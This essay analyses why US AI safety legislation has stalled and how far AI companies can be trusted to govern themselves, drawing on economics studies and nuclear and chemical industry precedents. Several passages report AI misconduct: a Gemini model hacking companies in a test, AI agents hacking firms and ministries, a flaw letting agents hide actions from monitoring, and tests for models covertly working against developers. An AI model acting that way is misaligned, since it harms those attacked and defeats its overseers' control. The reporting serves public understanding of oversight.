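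This lack of expertise matters greatly for enforcing a law, but it doesn't explain why Congress hasn't passed one. Obernolte is a computer engineer with a graduate degree in AI, and his bills still stalled. The shortage is also partly a result of congressional inaction, because bills to fix it have stalled too. One of them, the Workforce for AI Trust Act, is meant to increase the number of people who can work on AI governance. The Science Committee approved a bill of that name in 2024 and another in 2026.

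A bill can also fail because people with the power to stop it oppose it or want something incompatible with it. Republicans disagreed among themselves about children's safety, copyright and data centres, according to Axios' *White House AI rollout exposes widening rift* (2026), and Democrats were divided too. Groups representing industry, civil society and labour all opposed the June draft, as the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026) noted. The Republican senator John Kennedy, who was pushing a bill of his own, told Everett and Gold (2026), in *Congress’ AI safety window is closing*, that passing an AI bill before the midterms "would be impossible".

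The main dispute is over federal preemption, in which federal law displaces state law. Technology companies want one national standard, while many state legislators would rather have no federal law than one that cancels theirs. In June, 203 of these legislators signed a letter opposing the draft's three-year freeze on some state AI laws. Everett (2025), in *AI regulation delays plague Congress*, traces this dispute to congressional inaction. That makes it circular, because states legislate when Congress hasn't, and the dispute over their laws then keeps Congress from legislating.

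A frontier AI safety bill in Utah failed even though technology hadn't made it outdated. Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator, proposed the bill, and a House committee passed it without dissent. In February 2026 the White House wrote to the state Senate's majority leader that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill, which then died in the Senate, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). Fiefia plans to bring it back.

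**Rules tied too closely to one technology.** Lyria Bennett Moses, an Australian legal scholar, doubts that "keeping up" is a useful way to describe the problem. Her *Recurring Dilemmas* (2007) separates four problems. A new technology may call for a new rule, make it unclear how an old rule applies, make an old rule cover too much or too little, or leave an old rule with no purpose. Only some of these get worse when technology changes faster, and careful drafting can prevent some of them. The EU's sorting of AI systems by purpose came to cover too little, and China's synthetic media rules may have done the same.

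The cases suggest that Congress's delay is mainly due to political blockage. Badly fitting categories can't explain it, because Congress had no frontier law to go out of date. Procedure gives opponents many chances to block a bill, but the same Congress passed the permits bill in a few months. The EU's delay has more to do with procedure, its choice of categories and the long preparation period. The speed of AI was not the main cause of delay in either place.

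### The law that already exists

Most new technology creates no gap in the law. Bennett Moses points out in *Adapting the Law to Technological Change* that all conduct is already subject to law, and that killing someone is murder whether the killer uses bare hands or a new device.

Lina Khan, who chaired the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection and competition agency, from 2021 to 2025, applies this point to AI companies. She argues that executives talk as if they worked in a legal vacuum, when several old bodies of law already cover them:

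- Product liability law applies if a product is defective or dangerous.
- Tort law requires companies not to act negligently or recklessly.
- Consumer law forbids unfair or deceptive practices.
- Criminal law covers the worst conduct, and executives can be personally liable.

People are already using these laws. Florida's attorney general has sued OpenAI and Sam Altman, alleging that the company misrepresented ChatGPT as safe when minors could use it to get harmful content. OpenAI says its protections for younger users lead the industry. Khan notes that judges have allowed several lawsuits against AI companies past the first stage.

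Others go further and conclude that governments should mostly leave AI alone. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) describes a pattern in which a new invention provokes wonder, then fear, then legislation that proves brittle and protects established companies. It prefers the existing general tools of the common law, which judges develop case by case. Fairfield, in *Runaway Technology*, likewise holds that "law can keep up", since lawyers and judges adapt it constantly.

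Existing law works best for ordinary harms with an identifiable victim. A family can sue over a chatbot that encouraged a child to harm himself, although proving what caused the harm may be hard. Courts are much less useful against a catastrophe, because they mostly act after the damage, no company could pay for a pandemic, and a lawsuit rarely reveals a near miss that hurt nobody. Khan herself doesn't think the old laws are enough. She wants Congress to consider mandatory testing of advanced systems, independent supervision and breaking up the largest companies. Her argument shows that existing law applies to the companies, but not that it covers the decision to release a dangerous model.

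### Regulatory debt

Relying on old laws for too long also causes problems. Programmers speak of "technical debt" when they ship software full of shortcuts and later find that each new feature takes more work to add. Ramzanali and Lenhart (2026), in *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt*, argue that the US government has done the same with technology law by repeatedly stretching laws written for other industries and purposes, so that gaps build up.

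Their main example is privacy. In 1973 a federal advisory committee recommended a code for handling personal records that would ban secret databases and let people see and correct their own files. Congress wrote these principles into the Privacy Act of 1974 but applied them only to federal agencies. It then passed narrow laws as scandals arose, such as a 1988 law protecting video rental records after a reporter obtained a Supreme Court nominee's. When the internet arrived, the Federal Trade Commission had to rely on its general power over unfair and deceptive practices. AI developers now train models on data from the web and from data brokers, and no comprehensive federal privacy law covers this practice.

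This history is hard to reconcile with the pacing problem. Congress had workable principles in 1973, when computers filled rooms, and has had half a century to extend them to private companies. Other countries based their data protection laws on the same principles. Ramzanali and Lenhart attribute the American failure to a political turn against regulation in both parties from the late 1970s.

Ramzanali and Lenhart want Congress to create an expert agency that would handle testing, competition and data together. The risk is that trying to fix everything at once could become a reason to postpone the urgent parts. A duty to report dangerous incidents doesn't need to wait for a privacy law, and they accept that rules for a few frontier companies may be necessary now. They are right that such rules would leave a lot uncovered.

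### In defence of taking time

Some delay is useful. If the EU had finished the AI Act in the summer of 2022, it might have had no rules for general-purpose models and would have had to start amending the law within months. *Regulation of Inchoate Technologies* (2010) argues that while a technology is still taking shape, governments should regulate it differently from a settled one, and probably less. Newsom's veto also gave California time. He asked a group of experts for advice, and Wiener drew on their report when he wrote the narrower law that Newsom signed.

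Colorado was the first state to act but has achieved less. Its discrimination law, postponed in 2025, never took effect in its original form. In May 2026 Governor Polis signed a replacement based on giving people notice, which the privacy group EPIC said removes "many important safety and testing requirements", according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). The outcome can plausibly be blamed on hasty legislation, as people who favour slow law will argue, or on the postponement, as those who favour fast law will.

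Taking time over a law also lets the people who will live under it object. Obernolte and Trahan published their draft in June to invite comment, and Peters credits researchers, experts and civil society groups with improving the resulting bill. By November, Trahan had reversed its most disputed part, so that the federal rules would be a minimum and states could go further. The election surely contributed to that change too, but in a democracy bills should change in response to voters.

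Delay counts as deliberation only if someone uses the time to hear evidence or change the text. The EU did so for most of the 39 months before the AI Act entered into force. Congress has used its time much less well. Four of the ten bills that the House Science Committee approved in June 2026 had the same titles as bills it had approved in September 2024. The committee amended some of them the second time, but an AI literacy programme for schools probably did not need 21 months of deliberation.

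Waiting to legislate also means accepting risk, because companies keep releasing models in the meantime. Fiefia made this point about the proposed freeze on state laws when he said that "three years is a lifetime in AI" (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). In 2021 a developer could fairly say that nobody knew enough to write good rules for frontier systems, but in 2026 that argument no longer holds for safety frameworks and incident reports, which California already requires.

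## What do companies gain by acting before legislators do?

While legislators deliberate, companies can influence what the eventual law says, or whether there is one. They have three main ways of doing so:

- Restraint. A company limits itself a little so that a stricter law seems unnecessary. This is forestalling regulation.
- Growth. It wins so many customers that restricting the product would annoy a lot of voters.
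- Drafting. It helps legislators write the law and tries to get one it can live with.

None of these is sinister in itself. A factory that cuts its pollution to avoid a law still pollutes less. But the public needs to know how much it gave up in exchange.

### Doing a little to avoid a lot

The economists Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett (2000), in *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare*, modelled forestalling as a game in which firms first decide how far to restrain themselves. Citizens then decide whether to campaign for a stricter law, which takes money and effort because they have to inform themselves, organise and lobby. If they do, firms and citizens both try to influence the legislature, which sets a rule.

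In a hypothetical example, a strict law would be worth 50 to citizens and campaigning for it would cost them 15, so winning would leave them with 35. If firms voluntarily did something worth 36 to citizens, the law would add only 14, which is less than the campaign would cost. Citizens would keep the 36 and not campaign, and the firms would avoid both the law and the expense of lobbying against it. Maxwell and colleagues derive conditions under which self-regulation leaves everyone better off in this way, once the costs of political influence are included.

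But everyone is better off only compared with a political fight. Suppose a law would be worth 50 to citizens, but campaigning for it would cost them 40. Firms then need to offer only 11, because the law would add just 39 more, which is less than the campaign would cost. Citizens are slightly better off than if they had fought, which would have left them with 10, but much worse off than if they had got the law without a fight. So the restraint the public gets depends on what it costs to organise. Anything that raises that cost, such as secrecy about a product's risks or a super PAC on the other side, lets firms offer less.

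Maxwell and colleagues found some support for the model in data on toxic chemicals. Firms cut their releases more when the threat of regulation grew, which the economists measured by membership in conservation groups. The evidence is suggestive, but a place with many conservationists may also have customers and neighbours who press firms directly.

*Private Politics and Public Regulation* (Egorov and Harstad, 2017) presents a model in which the possibility of self-regulation saves administrative costs but also leads to delays. Delays may be tolerable when the harm is slow and reversible, but they could be very damaging if the harm is a catastrophe.

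AI also fits the optimistic version of the model badly in two ways. First, a factory that has installed a filter will probably keep using it, whereas an AI developer can quickly rewrite a safety policy once the campaign for a law has disbanded. Second, the citizens in the model could campaign for a law, but someone in Kenya who bears the risk of an American AI system has no such campaign to call off, so American firms have no reason to offer her anything.

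### Why firms want their rivals to join

A firm deciding whether to restrain itself has to guess what its rivals will do. Suppose a law would cost the firm 100 and has a 60% chance of passing, for an expected cost of 60. A voluntary measure would cost 20.

- If the whole industry joins, the chance of a law drops to 20%. The firm pays 20 for the measure and expects to lose another 20 to the law, so its total is 40. It has saved 20.
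- If only a few firms join, the chance drops to 50%. The firm pays 20 and expects to lose 50, so its total is 70. It would have done better to do nothing.

These numbers are invented too, but the rule is general. The measure pays only if it lowers the chance of the law by more than the measure's cost divided by the law's cost. In this example, that is 20 percentage points.

This tempts every firm to let the others do the work. A firm that stays out saves 20, and it gains overall unless its absence raises the chance of a law by more than 20 percentage points. Firms therefore have good reason to make joint pledges through a trade association or a government, where others would notice a refusal.

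### Tuna, cars and plastic bottles

The political scientists Neil Malhotra and Michael Tomz and the psychologist Benoît Monin tested whether forestalling works on people. Malhotra, Monin and Tomz (2018), in *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?*, ran experiments on American voters, environmental activists and government officials. ("Preempt" in their title just means getting in first.)

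The researchers used six environmental issues, including bluefin tuna, plastic packaging and genetically modified food. On cars, for example, they asked whether the government should require every new car to get at least 60 miles per gallon by 2020. Then they asked people to suppose that car companies had voluntarily agreed to reach 50, and asked again. Some people read about a weaker pledge of 40, which was close to the average the law already required across a company's cars and light trucks. They also varied whether all the companies had made the pledge or only half of them.

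The table shows how far support for regulation fell, in points on a 0–100 scale. Each range covers the results for the first, second and third issues people considered.

| Group | All firms, stronger pledge | All firms, weaker pledge | Half the firms, either pledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,374 supporters of the Audubon Society, a bird conservation group | 20–21 | 13–16 | 1–3 |
| 1,722 people who had signed a climate petition | 17–19 | 10–13 | 1 or less |
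| 923 government officials | 11–12 | 7–10 | 2 or less |

Support for regulation fell most among activists, which is striking because they would have to run any campaign for it. Malhotra and colleagues found that the wider public also became less keen on regulation, especially when every firm took part, but didn't distinguish between strong and weak pledges.

A later experiment with 608 officials varied the share of firms that joined. Support for regulation fell by about 3 points when half of them joined, 5 points at 75%, 8 points at 95%, and 13 or 14 points when all of them did. The last 5% of firms therefore accounted for about two-fifths of the effect. A single prominent hold-out, even a small one, could spoil an industry's attempt to head off regulation.

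In 2018 the researchers ran two more experiments, with about 2,000 people each, in which some participants answered only once. The results were much the same, which suggests that asking the same question twice had not pushed people to change their answers. The samples of officials are a bigger worry, because fewer than one in ten of those invited completed either survey, and most who did worked in local government. All the pledges were also hypothetical, and no participant had heard an opponent call them worthless.

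People can reasonably want less regulation after a pledge. If every fishing company really stayed out of 40% of the waters where bluefin tuna live, a ban on selling the fish would be less urgent. The public's failure to distinguish strong pledges from weak ones is more troubling, because it lets an industry get the same political benefit from a weak pledge, which costs less.

### When a company's example helps the law

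The legal scholars Dana and Nadler (2019), in *Regulation, Public Attitudes, and Private Governance*, found an effect in the opposite direction. In two studies of practices such as sustainable forestry and cage-free eggs, a company's announcement that it would adopt a practice could raise support for a law requiring it, though the effect differed with people's political orientation. Dana and Nadler had considered that people might either conclude that companies were already dealing with the problem or notice for the first time that there was a problem to regulate.

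The two sets of findings may be compatible. Dana and Nadler asked about laws requiring what the companies had already adopted, while Malhotra and colleagues asked about laws that went much further than the companies' pledges. So a company that stops buying eggs from caged hens might make it easier to pass a law against cages but harder to pass a law against egg farming. Neither study tested this directly, but it would explain why a company might welcome a law based on its own policy while opposing a stricter one.

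Applying any of this to AI takes some guesswork. Getting every firm to join should be easy in frontier AI, because there are so few. In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, agreed to voluntary commitments at the White House. The group included most of the leading American developers at the time. But developers in China took no part, and a firm that publishes its models for anyone to download can undo much of the benefit of its rivals' caution.

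The public would probably find it even harder to judge how strong an AI pledge is. A promise of 70% recycled plastic is obviously stronger than one of 30%, but a promise to test models for dangerous abilities has no such number. To judge it, a reader would need to know which tests, who runs them and what happens if a model fails.

Voters already distrust AI, though, so a pledge about AI may reassure them less than a pledge about packaging would. An industry might still gain by reassuring officials, since a few hesitant senators can stop a bill.

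### Growing until a ban hurts

In "Regulatory Entrepreneurship" (2017), the law professors Elizabeth Pollman and Jordan Barry use that term for a bolder strategy, in which a business makes changing the law a significant part of its plan. Such a company often starts in a legal grey area, grows until it is "too big to ban", and then mobilises its customers against attempts to ban it.

Uber, a well-known example, began carrying passengers in many cities whose taxi rules seemed to forbid it. In July 2015 the mayor of New York, Bill de Blasio, backed a cap on the growth of such services. Uber added a "de Blasio" view to its app, which showed customers the long waits they would supposedly face under the cap and invited them to complain to the city. The mayor dropped the plan that month. New York passed a cap in August 2018, by which time the number of for-hire cars had risen from about 63,000 to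 more than 100,000. Uber's strategy had delayed the cap by three years, and the city then had to regulate a much larger industry.

Uber's approach had some merit. Many taxi laws protected the owners of existing licences at passengers' expense, and legislators might never have changed them without a popular service that broke the rules. But taxi drivers lost income, and everyone else had to put up with more traffic.

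AI developers have followed this pattern most closely with copyright. They trained models on books, articles and pictures without knowing whether the courts would allow it, and then asked the government to protect the practice. Judges or legislators who object must now consider what would happen to models that millions of people use, which makes the decision much harder than refusing permission at the start would have been.

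Growth hasn't stopped every regulator. At the end of March 2023, four months after ChatGPT's release, Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' personal data. OpenAI blocked access in Italy and restored it four weeks later, after adding privacy notices, a way for people to object to the use of their data, and an age check. The authority got these concessions because it acted early and Italians could manage without a chatbot for a month. A regulator that suspended a model on which hospitals and tax offices relied would also have to justify disrupting their work.

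Acting before legislators do is easier for AI developers in the case of catastrophic risk than it was for Uber. Uber needed to get taxi laws changed or ignored, but in most places no law stood in the way of releasing a frontier model, so a developer there only needs to keep things as they are.

### Helping to write the law

Companies that expect a law have good reason to help write it. In May 2023 Sam Altman told a Senate subcommittee that he favoured a new agency to license the most powerful AI models. A month later, TIME reported that OpenAI had lobbied European officials in 2022 to keep general-purpose systems from counting as high-risk by default under the AI Act. The two positions are consistent, since a company can want licences for the strongest models without wanting heavy obligations for every chatbot. But calling for regulation in general commits a company to very little, so its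 response to an actual bill is much better evidence of what it wants.

Some companies may even want a strict law. Dana and Nadler cite earlier work on firms that adopt costly measures to trigger tougher regulation and raise their rivals' costs. A duty to test models would cost less for a developer that already employs a large safety team than for a new competitor. This advantage alone is not a reason to reject the duty, since a rule against dumping chemicals also favours firms that don't dump them.

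On the most favourable view, early action shows legislators what is possible. Anthropic published a policy in September 2023 that tied its safety measures to the dangerous abilities of its models. OpenAI published its own version that December, and Google DeepMind followed in May 2024. When California's legislators wrote SB 53, which requires large frontier developers to publish such a framework and follow it, they had working examples to copy. Companies could hardly call this impossible when several were already doing it. Anthropic endorsed the bill before the governor signed it.

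This is roughly what one hopes for from a developer that argues that somebody has to decide for now. It decides, publishes what it does, and then supports a law that takes the choice away from it.

How much choice such a law takes away depends on how closely it copies company practice. California requires developers to publish a framework but lets each one set its own thresholds for catastrophic risk. Starting from company practice saves legislators a lot of work, but they can also adopt the companies' answers to questions that voters might have answered differently. A framework shows what a developer was willing to do when nobody could make it do more, so it is a sensible minimum for a law but a poor guide to how much the law could require.

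Government rules that follow company commitments can also be revoked. In October 2023 President Biden issued an executive order that required developers of the most powerful models to report their safety tests to the government. The order overlapped with the commitments companies had made that July but went further. President Trump revoked it on his first day back in office, in January 2025.

### The campaign for federal preemption

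Companies that don't want to follow state laws can ask Congress to override those laws. Uber's dispute with Austin, Texas, is a precedent at the city and state level. In May 2016 Austin voters rejected a measure, backed by more than $8 million from Uber and its rival Lyft, that would have spared the companies' drivers from fingerprint checks. Both companies left the city, then returned a year later when the Texas legislature overrode Austin's rules. The result was democratic in a way, since Texans had elected that legislature, but it went against the people who had voted on the question itself.

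OpenAI proposed a bargain of this sort for AI in March 2025, when it sent the White House its ideas for a national AI plan. Developers would accept some restraint by cooperating voluntarily with the federal government, and in return Congress would give them relief from state bills, of which OpenAI counted 781 that year.

That May, the House of Representatives passed the budget bill containing the ten-year moratorium on state AI laws. In the Senate, Ted Cruz, a Republican from Texas, tied the moratorium to federal broadband money. Republican governors objected, and so did Dario Amodei, who called it "far too blunt" in the New York Times and asked for a federal transparency standard instead. Marsha Blackburn, a Republican from Tennessee, which protects musicians from AI copies of their voices, tried to negotiate a shorter version with Cruz, then gave up and moved to strike the whole moratorium.

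Opposition to federal preemption was less solid than the Senate's 99 to 1 vote for her amendment suggests. Even Cruz voted to remove the moratorium once its defeat was clear. That autumn, supporters tried and failed to add similar language to the annual defence bill.

President Trump then acted alone, issuing an order in December 2025. A president can't repeal state laws, so the order worked indirectly. Besides setting up the task force to challenge state AI laws, he told the Commerce Department to list the ones it considered too burdensome, and told officials to look for ways to withhold some federal money from states that had them. He also asked his advisers to draft a law for Congress. Their March 2026 framework would stop states from regulating AI development but let them keep their general laws against fraud and harm to children. They also advised Congress not to create a new federal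 body to regulate AI.

| Proposal | What it would do to state laws | What federal rules for frontier developers would replace them |
|---|---|---|
| Moratorium, 2025 | Bar states from enforcing most AI-specific laws for ten years | None |
| Executive order, December 2025 | Challenge them in court and put federal money at risk | None, though it asked for a draft law |
| White House framework, March 2026 | Stop states from regulating AI development | No new regulator; existing agencies would oversee uses of AI |
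| Obernolte and Trahan's draft, June 2026 | Freeze some of them for three years | Safety rules written into federal law |
| Trahan's outline, November 2026 | Let stronger ones stand | Safety rules as a national minimum |

### One rulebook or none?

The best argument for federal preemption is partly democratic. A developer trains one frontier model, sells it in all fifty states, and can't easily make a separate version for each, so the strictest large state may end up setting the rules for the whole country. If that state is California, Texans would be subject to rules made by legislators they didn't elect, whereas Congress represents both states.

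American law already allows one state's rules to have considerable effects in other states, however. In 2023 the Supreme Court rejected a challenge to California's ban on selling pork from pigs kept in very small pens, although farmers elsewhere raise nearly all the pigs. If people in other states object to California's influence, their members of Congress can pass a national rule. But on this argument, they can't fairly cancel California's rule and leave everyone, including Californians, without one.

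Companies also complain about the cost of complying with fifty different laws. This is a real problem for a start-up that sells recruitment software in 20 states, each with its own definition of discrimination. It is a much smaller problem for frontier developers, who can afford the lawyers and face few state safety laws. Those laws are also fairly similar. Before signing New York's RAISE Act, Governor Kathy Hochul secured an agreement to amend it to bring it closer to California's law. The cost of compliance therefore doesn't justify removing the safety laws that apply to frontier developers.

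Critics charge that federal preemption removes rules without replacing them. That was true of the 2025 moratorium and, on frontier safety, largely true of the March framework. It was less fair to the June draft, which offered federal safety rules in exchange for the freeze, and it doesn't apply to Trahan's outline. People who support "one national standard" may have any of these proposals in mind, so the phrase doesn't make clear whether federal rules would replace the ones removed.

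In a 1967 compromise, Congress barred states from setting their own emission standards for new vehicles but let California apply for permission to set stricter ones. It later allowed other states to adopt California's standards, so carmakers faced two standards instead of fifty. A similar arrangement for AI would give developers most of the uniformity they ask for, while still letting one state set stricter rules if the national ones proved too weak.

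The history of car emissions also suggests that state laws should stay in force until a federal law is ready. The legal scholars E. Donald Elliott, Bruce Ackerman and John Millian argued in 1985 that carmakers came to accept federal regulation in the 1960s because they feared differing state rules. If Congress had overridden state rules first, the industry would have had much less reason to accept a federal law.

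Voluntary restraint depends on the same threat of legislation. The firm in the invented example was willing to spend 20 because it faced a 60% chance of a law that would cost it 100. If Congress stops the states from legislating and passes nothing itself, that chance falls almost to zero, and the firm gains almost nothing by spending the 20. Developers who restrain themselves out of conviction might continue, but the others would lose their main reason to do so.

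## How good is the case for letting AI companies govern themselves?

Self-governance, in which a company or industry sets, monitors and enforces its own rules, could work well whatever the motive. Some developers may hold back out of conviction, but one that restrains itself only to head off a law will do no more than the threat requires. Whether self-governance works matters a lot. Rost includes the labs' voluntary commitments in his comparison of governance arrangements because, he argues, they are the mechanism now operating for the most capable AI systems. That understates the role of California's and the EU's laws, which already apply to these companies, but no American law requires a developer to get permission before it releases a model.

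### Four reasons to let them

Companies can act faster than legislatures. Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* compares political institutions to Treebeard, a character in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a full day to say hello. A developer can stop a training run the afternoon it decides to, but it can restart the run just as quickly, and it can act only on problems it has noticed and is willing to admit. According to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*, Google disclosed on 18 September 2026, after the Wall Street Journal asked, that its Gemini model had hacked three companies in a test the previous May. A public agency that already has the necessary powers can also act quickly, as Italy's data protection authority did with ChatGPT.

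Developers also know their own systems best. Anthropic found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems (Mathur, *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*), which no visiting inspector could have done. But insiders miss things. When the evaluation groups METR and Redwood Research reviewed OpenAI's internal systems in 2026, they found several new vulnerabilities, including one that would have let AI agents hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI told the reviewers it had patched everything that affected its production safeguards, but they hadn't verified the fixes (The Straits Times, *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul*, 2026). Companies' inside knowledge is an equally good reason for them to do most of the safety work and to let outsiders examine it.

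A company can apply its rules across borders more easily than a country can apply its laws. Anthropic can change how Claude behaves in Kenya and Korea on the same day, which no parliament can do. But Anthropic can do this only for Claude, and it has no control over developers in China. Amodei seems to accept this limit, since he wants governments, not companies, to seek an understanding with China and to deal with the risk that an authoritarian government would secretly break it.

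Self-governance is easiest to defend as a stopgap. The companies that made voluntary commitments at the White House in 2023 said they would keep them until regulations covering the same issues came into force. More than three years later, Congress has passed none. States have started to fill the gap. Tam, in *United States*, notes that New York's safety law takes effect in January 2027 and that Illinois will require annual independent audits from 2028. In Washington, by Lau and colleagues' count, the Democrats will have at least 56 of the 60 senators they need to end debate, and President Trump has threatened to veto any AI bill he disagrees with. The stopgap could therefore last for years, so the public also has to ask how well it works.

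### Four reasons not to

A company that decides whether its own product is safe has a financial stake in the answer. On 19 November 2026, Anthropic raised $81 billion in the largest stock market debut on record, and the value of its shares now depends partly on how soon it releases its next model. Khan offers Meta as a warning. Meta began setting up bodies to oversee itself around 2018. Almost a decade later, she writes, jury trials revealed that it had been concealing evidence that its products seriously harmed children and teenagers.

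The Business Times opinion column *Big Tech should not get to decide unilaterally* (2026) claims that no other sector lets companies assess their own products' risks and decide whether to release them. This isn't quite right, because American carmakers certify their own cars and sell them without prior government approval. But a public agency writes the safety standards the cars must meet and can order a recall.

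Defenders of self-governance reply that safety can be profitable. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reported that Anthropic's shares rose when it announced a pause in November. In September Amodei described the company's strategy as a "race to the top", in which it makes rivals compete on safety by showing that a careful developer can succeed commercially. In his second essay, he writes that when a candidate joins Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He claims that those companies soon become much more interested in the practice.

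This mechanism is believable and probably does spread good habits. But it works only for practices that job candidates, customers or investors can see and care about. A one-day rise in a share price shows that investors liked the announcement, but it doesn't show that the models became safer. *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, a blog commentary, adds that Anthropic has to stay near the frontier to set an example there, which pushes its rivals to go faster too.

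Competition also punishes restraint. A company that stops for six months may lose customers and staff to one that doesn't. Amodei's answer is coordination. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argued that developers must slow the pace at which they improve their models, so that work on risks can keep up. He proposed three steps, which NDTV Profit's *A 90-Day Wait Before AI Can Build Better AI?* sets out:

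- Frontier companies should give outside evaluators continuing, employee-like access, with the freedom to publish what they find, subject to limited confidentiality and security restrictions.
- Companies in democratic countries should agree on common safety standards and on limits to unchecked growth in capabilities. Governments may need to give them limited exemptions from antitrust law to do so.
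- Governments should seek coordination worldwide, particularly with China.

The antitrust exemption is the awkward part of the plan because it would let competitors agree to delay their products. Antitrust law exists to prevent such agreements, and outsiders would struggle to tell a safety agreement from a cartel. Khan objects to the plan for a similar reason, saying it lets the companies police themselves. That is a harsh summary of the September essay, which began with outside evaluators. It fits Amodei's November position even less well, because by then he wanted regulators to have the power to block training and releases.

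Self-governance also lacks penalties. The Business Times column says that AI agents hacked companies and government ministries without consequences, while a human employee who did the same would face criminal charges. The Federal Trade Commission had already opened an investigation into several leading AI companies when the column appeared, so it would be fairer to say that there had been no consequences yet.

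Voluntary promises can also acquire some legal force. The law firm Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (2026) points out that they can gradually shape what people expect of a reasonable company, even one that never signed. A court could then hold a careless developer to its rivals' promises. A company that advertises a safeguard it doesn't have may also be deceiving its customers. But deception law can penalise only companies that promise something, so their lawyers will advise them to promise less.

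The last objection is that there may be nobody outside the company checking what it does. This objection is somewhat weaker than it was. Altman pledged in September to match Anthropic's commitment to embedded evaluators, and on 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with the outside groups Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Apollo will have six people inside OpenAI for four months. They will test, among other things, whether models could covertly work against their developers and whether OpenAI's safeguards would detect it.

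Apollo will publish two reports. OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential information, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish anything based on conversations with staff unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently, though it may tell readers when OpenAI has refused. These are decent terms for an arrangement no law required. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the blog post that describes them, welcomes the agreements but argues they fall short of the employee-level access Altman had promised. The agreements are also temporary, and OpenAI chose the evaluators.

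### Nuclear plants and chemical plants

The best example of an industry governing itself well is American nuclear power. In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. By the end of that year, the country's nuclear operators had founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to set standards and inspect one another. The political scientist Joseph Rees titled his 1994 book about INPO *Hostages of Each Other*, which describes the operators' motive. Another accident anywhere could have shut down every plant in the country, so each operator had a reason to care how the worst of them behaved.

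INPO graded each plant by sending a team that included experienced staff from other companies. At a yearly meeting, chief executives learned how their plants compared with everyone else's. Poor grades were embarrassing and could raise a company's insurance costs. Over the 1980s, emergency shutdowns became much rarer and other measures of safety improved. INPO doesn't deserve all the credit, since the government's Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) tightened its own supervision in the same period.

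Peer pressure sometimes worked only when the regulator also acted. INPO spent years criticising the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania, but its owner did little. In March 1987 the NRC ordered the plant to shut down after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO then sent the company's board a scathing assessment of its management, and the top executives left. Rees concluded that INPO's authority depended on the regulator behind it. But in 2002 workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that acid had eaten a large hole in the reactor's lid, which both INPO's and the government's inspectors had missed.

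The chemical industry regulated itself more loosely. In December 1984, a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The American industry's trade association later adopted Responsible Care, a set of codes on issues such as pollution and emergency planning, and required its members to sign up. At first, the association used no independent inspectors and didn't expel companies that ignored the codes.

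Andrew King and Michael Lenox's *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000) compared the progress of the programme's members from 1987 to 1996 with that of other chemical firms, using the toxic emissions that factories had to report to the federal government. Members improved no faster than the other firms and, if anything, more slowly. King and Lenox suggested that firms could benefit from the programme's reputation without doing the work, because nobody punished them. A later study by Shanti Gamper-Rabindran and Stephen Finger (2013) found that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by about 16% compared with similar plants outside the programme. In the 2000s the association began to require outside certification, which suggests that it had also recognised the problem.

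The two industries differ in several ways at once, so nobody can say which difference mattered most. But frontier AI looks more like the chemical industry in most of these ways.

| Condition | Nuclear operators | Chemical firms in the 1990s | Frontier developers in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One firm's accident hurts all of them | Very much | Somewhat | Somewhat |
| Firms don't compete for customers | Mostly true, as local monopolies | No | No |
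| Inspectors come from outside the firm | Yes | No | Just starting |
| Bad results cost the firm something | Insurance, embarrassment, executives' jobs | Very little | Mostly reputation |
| A public regulator can close the operation | Yes | Under pollution law, but not for breaking the codes | No federal AI regulator |

Limited competition may be the hardest condition for AI companies to meet. A nuclear operator in Ohio could share its safety methods with one in Georgia without losing customers, because each had its own territory, but OpenAI and Anthropic compete for the same customers. AI companies also face a weaker shared threat, because an accident at one brings investigators to all of them but may also send that company's customers to a rival. This difference would probably disappear only after a catastrophe, too late to prevent the harm.

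### What sixteen companies did with their promises

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) provides the best evidence on whether AI companies keep their promises. It examines the eight commitments of 2023, which covered testing, security and public trust. Seven companies made these commitments at first, eight more joined in September 2023, and Apple followed in July 2024.

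Wang and colleagues split the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, such as "Internal red-teaming", which means having staff attack a model to find its weaknesses. A company scored a point for an indicator if its own publications up to 31 December 2024 contained sufficient evidence. Two researchers separately scored all 480 company-indicator pairs and agreed on 76% of them, and the whole team settled the rest.

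The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest with 83%, followed by Anthropic with 80%, Google with 77% and Microsoft with 73%. Apple scored lowest with 13%. Members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for developers of the most advanced models, averaged 74%, and the other companies averaged 41%. The low average therefore reflects firms like Salesforce and Adobe more than the companies whose models worry people most.

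The companies scored worst on protecting model weights, the numbers that a model learns in training. Anyone who steals them can run the model without the developer's safeguards. The companies' scores average about 17%, although the paper gives 22.9% in one place. Eleven companies scored zero. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft did best, each meeting two of the three indicators.

A company that scored zero here may still protect its model weights well. Wang and colleagues could give credit only for what companies had published, and only one of the eight commitments was a promise to publish anything. But secrecy doesn't fully excuse the low scores, since for each of the three indicators, at least one company found something it could safely publish that met it.

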